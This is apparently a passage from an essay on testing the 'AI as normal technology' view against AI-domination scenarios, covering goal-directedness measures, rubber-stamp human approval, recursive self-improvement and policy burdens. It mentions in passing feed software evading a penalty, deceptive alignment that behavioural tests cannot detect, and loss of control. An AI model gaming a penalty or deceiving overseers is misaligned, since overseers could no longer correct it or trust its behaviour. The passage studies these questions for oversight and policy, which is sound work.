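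The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many AI models, because the training process adapts but the model stops adapting once training ends. A regulator who tested only the finished model could therefore miss the optimiser, which may be the company that keeps retraining it.

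The definition also exposed a weakness in a proposal for safer feeds. Other researchers had suggested rewarding a feed for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would gain no reward by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies commonly build such models from past users' behaviour. If people began to react differently to what the feed showed them, the predictions would change, and the feed would change with them. The feed could therefore still be influencing people in pursuit of a goal.

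There is good evidence that organisations adapt around rules. English hospitals, for example, met a target for getting patients into beds by counting trolleys as beds. But people made those choices, and sceptics also expect people to look for loopholes. To test whether a feed's software does this without people, a platform could penalise angry posts for a random half of its users, then let the software adjust without engineers. If frightening rumours replaced the angry posts and kept people scrolling just as long, the software would have got around the penalty without human help.

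The speed of this adaptation also matters. Suppose a regulator takes 12 months to notice and ban each harmful tactic, and the system takes three months to find another. The public is exposed to harm for 12 months out of every 15, or 80% of the time. If the regulator took one month, the share would fall to 25%. Sceptics could accept that the system is an optimiser and still expect people to control it, as long as regulators can work that quickly.

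### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score based on how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. If a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction on that assumption gives each such move a probability of 0.8. The score compares this prediction with tossing a coin:

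(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two choices. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores only 28% of the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. An investigator can also test a range of possible goals, which would help if a feed seemed to be changing its users but nobody knew in which direction.

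A low score may just mean that the system is bad at the task, so Everitt and colleagues first measure an agent's abilities, then check how fully it uses them to pursue the goal. Looking inside a model may also help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small, freely available OpenAI model find its way through simple mazes. Inside the model, they found traces of a rough map that included its own position and the goal.

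Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone watching only those moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. Arghal and colleagues also warn that watching behaviour cannot rule out deceptive alignment.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and the observer decides which of these goals to test for. The calculations also become unmanageable when two mice respond to each other. This is a serious limitation for markets and social media, where millions of people and programs respond to one another. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*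 (Xu and Rivera, 2024) called for substantial further research before anyone relied on such measures to evaluate models.

Regulators need not wait for that research, because they can change a rule and watch what happens without determining the system's goals. A low score would not prove a system safe anyway, since a system could dominate society without having goals.

### Measure the need for people

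Both camps expect AI to take over more tasks, so the number of automated tasks is weak evidence for either. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say people would still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the people in those jobs have any real control.

Suppose an insurer's staff approve 99% of its AI's recommendations. The AI may nearly always be right, or the staff may have stopped checking. A manager could find out by secretly adding 100 recommendations that are clearly wrong. If the staff reject 90 of them, people are still making the decisions, but if they reject only five, their approval is a formality.

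Existing figures, such as Anthropic's, mostly show how people use AI, not whether an organisation could manage without AI or without its staff. A union could estimate how long a company would keep running during a strike, and repeat the estimate every year. If that time grew from two days to two years, the staff would have lost most of their bargaining power, even if none had lost their jobs.

An interruption in service would show how much customers depend on AI. When Anthropic disabled its two models, customers had only hours to adjust. A survey could record which customers switched to another model, which went back to using staff and which stopped work. Such surveys would be more useful if researchers prepared the questions before the next interruption.

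### Track AI research

The two camps disagree most about self-improvement. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a recursive self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overturn the sceptics' assumptions about what it cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a better technical design would not remove them. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

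Researchers should look for two separate changes: AI research that keeps up its pace over several generations of AI systems without human direction, and a matching acceleration outside the laboratory, in hospitals, factories and government offices. The first change alone would be a warning but would leave most of the normal-technology view intact, while both together would be very strong evidence against it.

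The AI Futures Project calls a useful milestone on the way to the first change the "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. OpenAI's researchers considered a milder version of this choice in the survey where they said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best agents.

Companies' figures suggest that AI is speeding up research, but people still direct it. The size of the speed-up is hard to establish. The AI Futures Project wishes it had better estimates, and says its own figure for early 2025 was too high. A company could run a more direct test by giving the same small model and computing budget to two teams, one of only AI agents and the other directed by people. If the agents stopped finding improvements after two rounds while the other team continued to find them, human judgement would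 still be essential.

Even good data might not end the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the July 2025 workshop, warns that the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose AI comes to do 95% of the tasks. One side could say that the remaining 5% will soon follow, and the other could say that those tasks had always limited the pace of research. Each side would have to say beforehand what evidence would change its mind. According to the joint statement, its signatories were already working together on measures to distinguish their two futures.

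Some of these commitments will be hard to judge. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, but people could argue for years about whether a particular assistant met the description.

Private companies also hold much of the evidence. Toner and colleagues say that outsiders depend almost entirely on what these companies choose to release. They describe a possible future in which research accelerates enormously inside a company but has few visible effects until the company uses the resulting systems.

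### Who should have to prove their case

Waiting for decisive results may be dangerous. The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that a new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built their work and habits around the technology, which makes it hard to change.

Trivedi and colleagues use the dilemma to answer critics who want to see a systemic failure before changing how researchers build AI. They say this demand puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The lack of a catastrophe so far may only mean that current systems are too limited, or not yet widespread enough, to cause one. They also claim that recommender systems have measurably increased polarisation, which is more than the experiments on real feeds support. In those experiments, X's ranking did not change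 people's attachment to their party.

Sceptics can point out that laws, too, are hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that governments will do better by preparing for surprises than by trying to prevent every harm. They say that by September 2025 the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while the harm flattering chatbots did to some people had surprised most observers. A government that had legislated early might well have chosen the wrong target.

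How much evidence a government needs should depend partly on what the policy costs. Suppose domination would do 100 units of harm and a policy adopted now would prevent it completely. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of domination, multiplied by 100, exceeds that cost. At a probability of 24%, a policy costing 10 units is worthwhile but one costing 50 is not, while at 71% both are. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate the probability reliably, and the calculation also assumes that the policy works. But it shows why someone could reasonably support independent audits today and still want much stronger evidence before backing a ban.

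Starting with light measures is also risky if there is little time. Amodei has argued that regulation of loss-of-control risks should start with transparency, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. He also warned that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this approach dangerously naive given Amodei's own timeline, which put powerful AI only one or two years away. A government might need most of that time to pass the first law.

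The two camps agree on transparency. The joint statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and faster sharing of information about new abilities and safety incidents. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from 2026, calls current public disclosure about AI development minimal. It suggests that companies report how far they have automated their research, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong. Such reports would supply much of the missing data for the fifth test and some for the second. They would not stop a dangerous system, so governments would also have to decide in advance which results would lead them to act.
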